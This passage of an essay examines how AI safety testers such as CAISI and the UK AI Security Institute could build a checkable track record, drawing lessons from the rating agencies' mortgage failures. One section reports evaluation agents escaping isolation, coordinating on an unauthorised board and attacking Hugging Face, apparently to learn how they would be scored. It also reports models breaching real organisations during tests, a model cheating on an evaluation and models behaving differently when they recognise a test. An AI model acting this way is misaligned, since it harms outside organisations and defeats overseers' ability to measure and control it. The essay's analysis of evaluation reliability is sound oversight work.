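There are also few AI models to learn from, whereas the rating agencies had thousands of rated mortgage securities. Suppose a tester had cleared 40 models, roughly the number of evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026, and none had caused a disaster. If each model had a 7% chance of causing one, the chance of a clean record would still be 5.5%. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of a clean record would be 45%. Forty models without a disaster therefore can't show that the tester's error rate is low enough for the worst dangers.

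AI models change quickly, so even a good record may soon be out of date. In its first public trends report, the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, their length almost triples in a year. A test that suited last year's models may be too easy to measure this year's.

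Test results also depend on the setting. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results applied outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more when researchers test a larger system or several agents together than when they test one model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

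No market price measures the danger of a particular model. A developer's share price reflects its sales, its competitors and much else, and a private developer may not have one. Developers do have some useful signals internally. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September that it had stopped multiple possible efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such near misses happen more often than disasters and could show whether a test had underestimated a model's danger, but the tester needs the developer to report them.

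Officials will also have fewer chances to discover the mistake when the American cyber tests wrongly score a model below the secret threshold for a covered frontier model, because the government will give that model less attention.

### What the American government keeps secret

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not explain why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

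Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal article, which prompted the letter from Senator Budd's office, appeared on June 9. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that his unnamed sources described the halt in CAISI's publications as a pause while the government carried out the new executive order. A pause during a change of procedure is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but this one had still not ended in November.

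The order's benchmark is classified, and the White House also kept the framework for using it confidential. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to CBS News, the White House had given no date for publication by September 10. Neither the government nor the developers have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but nobody outside could check what the reviewers had found.

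*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the government's testing rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for the rules to be published in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and obtained 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September.

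Scale AI kept the 600 questions in its DualChem test secret, partly so that developers couldn't train their models on them, its policy head told FedScoop. A public test of hacking skills could also point attackers to weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Scale still published overall DualChem results for about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

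Security is a weaker argument for hiding a test's error rate. The British government published general findings from two years of testing, including a rise in models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Such figures give attackers little help and let outsiders compare the institute's earlier and later findings.

### Setting the standard and applying it

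In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is wrong, the director is best placed to discover this but would then have to admit the mistake. Liu argued that the framework includes no outside party with the technical expertise to catch errors.

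The director shares responsibility for the benchmark with the Treasury secretary and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). These two officials could question a decision if they have the staff. However, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's "gutting of agencies" had undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. If the officials have too few experts, they may notice as little as the rating agencies' small surveillance teams did.

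Liu proposed that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict other work, so they do not depend on developers' money. The government would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledged that the extra step would take time and resources but thought the burden manageable.

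This would allow cleared experts to check a classified test without publishing it. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also funds these centers, so the centers might be reluctant to embarrass their sponsor. They would be more independent if they could report serious disagreements directly to Congress or an inspector general.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 a failure in an AI test became public. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on July 16 that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack from July 11 to 13, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

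METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

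Earlier tests had shown some signs of this behaviour. The cheating METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol in June resembles the agents' interest in how the evaluation scored them. But METR's main estimate, the model's time horizon, was not a forecast of how often agents would attack outside companies, so the July attack can't show whether that estimate was right. The developers' assumption that their test systems were isolated was easier to check, and it was wrong.

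The attack also fits Reuel's warning about groups of agents. Testing one agent could not have shown what hundreds would do once they could exchange messages. Developers and testers now have a specific behaviour to look for. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to announce by December 31 how they will monitor models' unexpected access to other systems.

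These incidents became known partly because they harmed organisations that could notice an intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. If a model quietly helped one person develop a weapon, there might be no victim to report it until much later. A tester that waits for incidents will therefore learn much more about obvious failures than about hidden ones.

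### What a track record for AI testers would contain

A useful record would start with dated predictions that can turn out to be wrong, such as "There is a 10% chance that outside researchers will get around this model's weapons safeguards within six months." "This model appears safe" is too vague to check. If a tester made the 10% prediction for 20 models and researchers got around the safeguards of two, the result would match the prediction. If they got around the safeguards of eight, the prediction would almost certainly have been too optimistic. If the 10% estimate were right and the models were independent, researchers would succeed with eight or more only about 0.04% of the time.

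The British estimate of an eight-month doubling time is a simpler example. In May 2026 the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that progress was running ahead of the earlier trend. Because the first estimate was public and gave a number, readers could see that it had understated the pace of later progress.

The tester should also state how often its test misses a known danger. It could plant dangerous abilities in 50 versions of a model without telling the testing staff, then count how many versions they miss. If they miss five, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but with so few versions the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. The staff might also miss a larger share of dangers that nobody thought to plant.

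After a fixed period, someone should compare each prediction with what happened. If a developer fixes a model because of a warning, the danger may disappear before anyone can confirm it, so the tester could keep the original version in a secure facility and examine it again with better methods. The tester should also retest models that people still use whenever it improves its test. S&P and Moody's failed to do this with old securities in 2006.

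Finally, a separate team should repeat a random sample of the tests. If 20% of a tester's results are seriously wrong, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% are wrong, the chance is 40%. The second team needs its own methods to recognise a mistake, and the first tester must not choose the sample.

Small checks can reveal serious problems. In November 2007 Fitch examined the files of 45 subprime loans and found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one. It had chosen risky loans, many with early missed payments, so the result did not describe all subprime lending. But the agencies could have read a few dozen files years earlier, while they were still rating the securities.

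Having more than one assessor may also encourage each to keep its work up to date. Morkoetter, Stebler and Westerfeld (2015), in *Rating Agencies and Information Efficiency*, studied 154,600 tranches of American mortgage securities and found that agencies put more effort into revising their ratings when several agencies had rated a tranche. The additional ratings may not have caused the extra effort, since issuers may have sought more ratings for securities that attracted more attention anyway.

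Much of this record could remain classified if independent experts with security clearance could inspect it. The public could still see how many predictions the tester had made, how many had failed and how often repeated tests had given different results. The tester could also publish a digital fingerprint of each secret prediction on the day it was made, so that inspectors could later confirm nobody had changed it.

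A tester that predicts common failures well could still be wrong about rare ones. For example, it might predict very accurately how long safeguards will last against researchers but misjudge whether a model can help make a new weapon. The rating agencies had decades of experience with corporate bonds, but that did not prepare them to rate CDOs.
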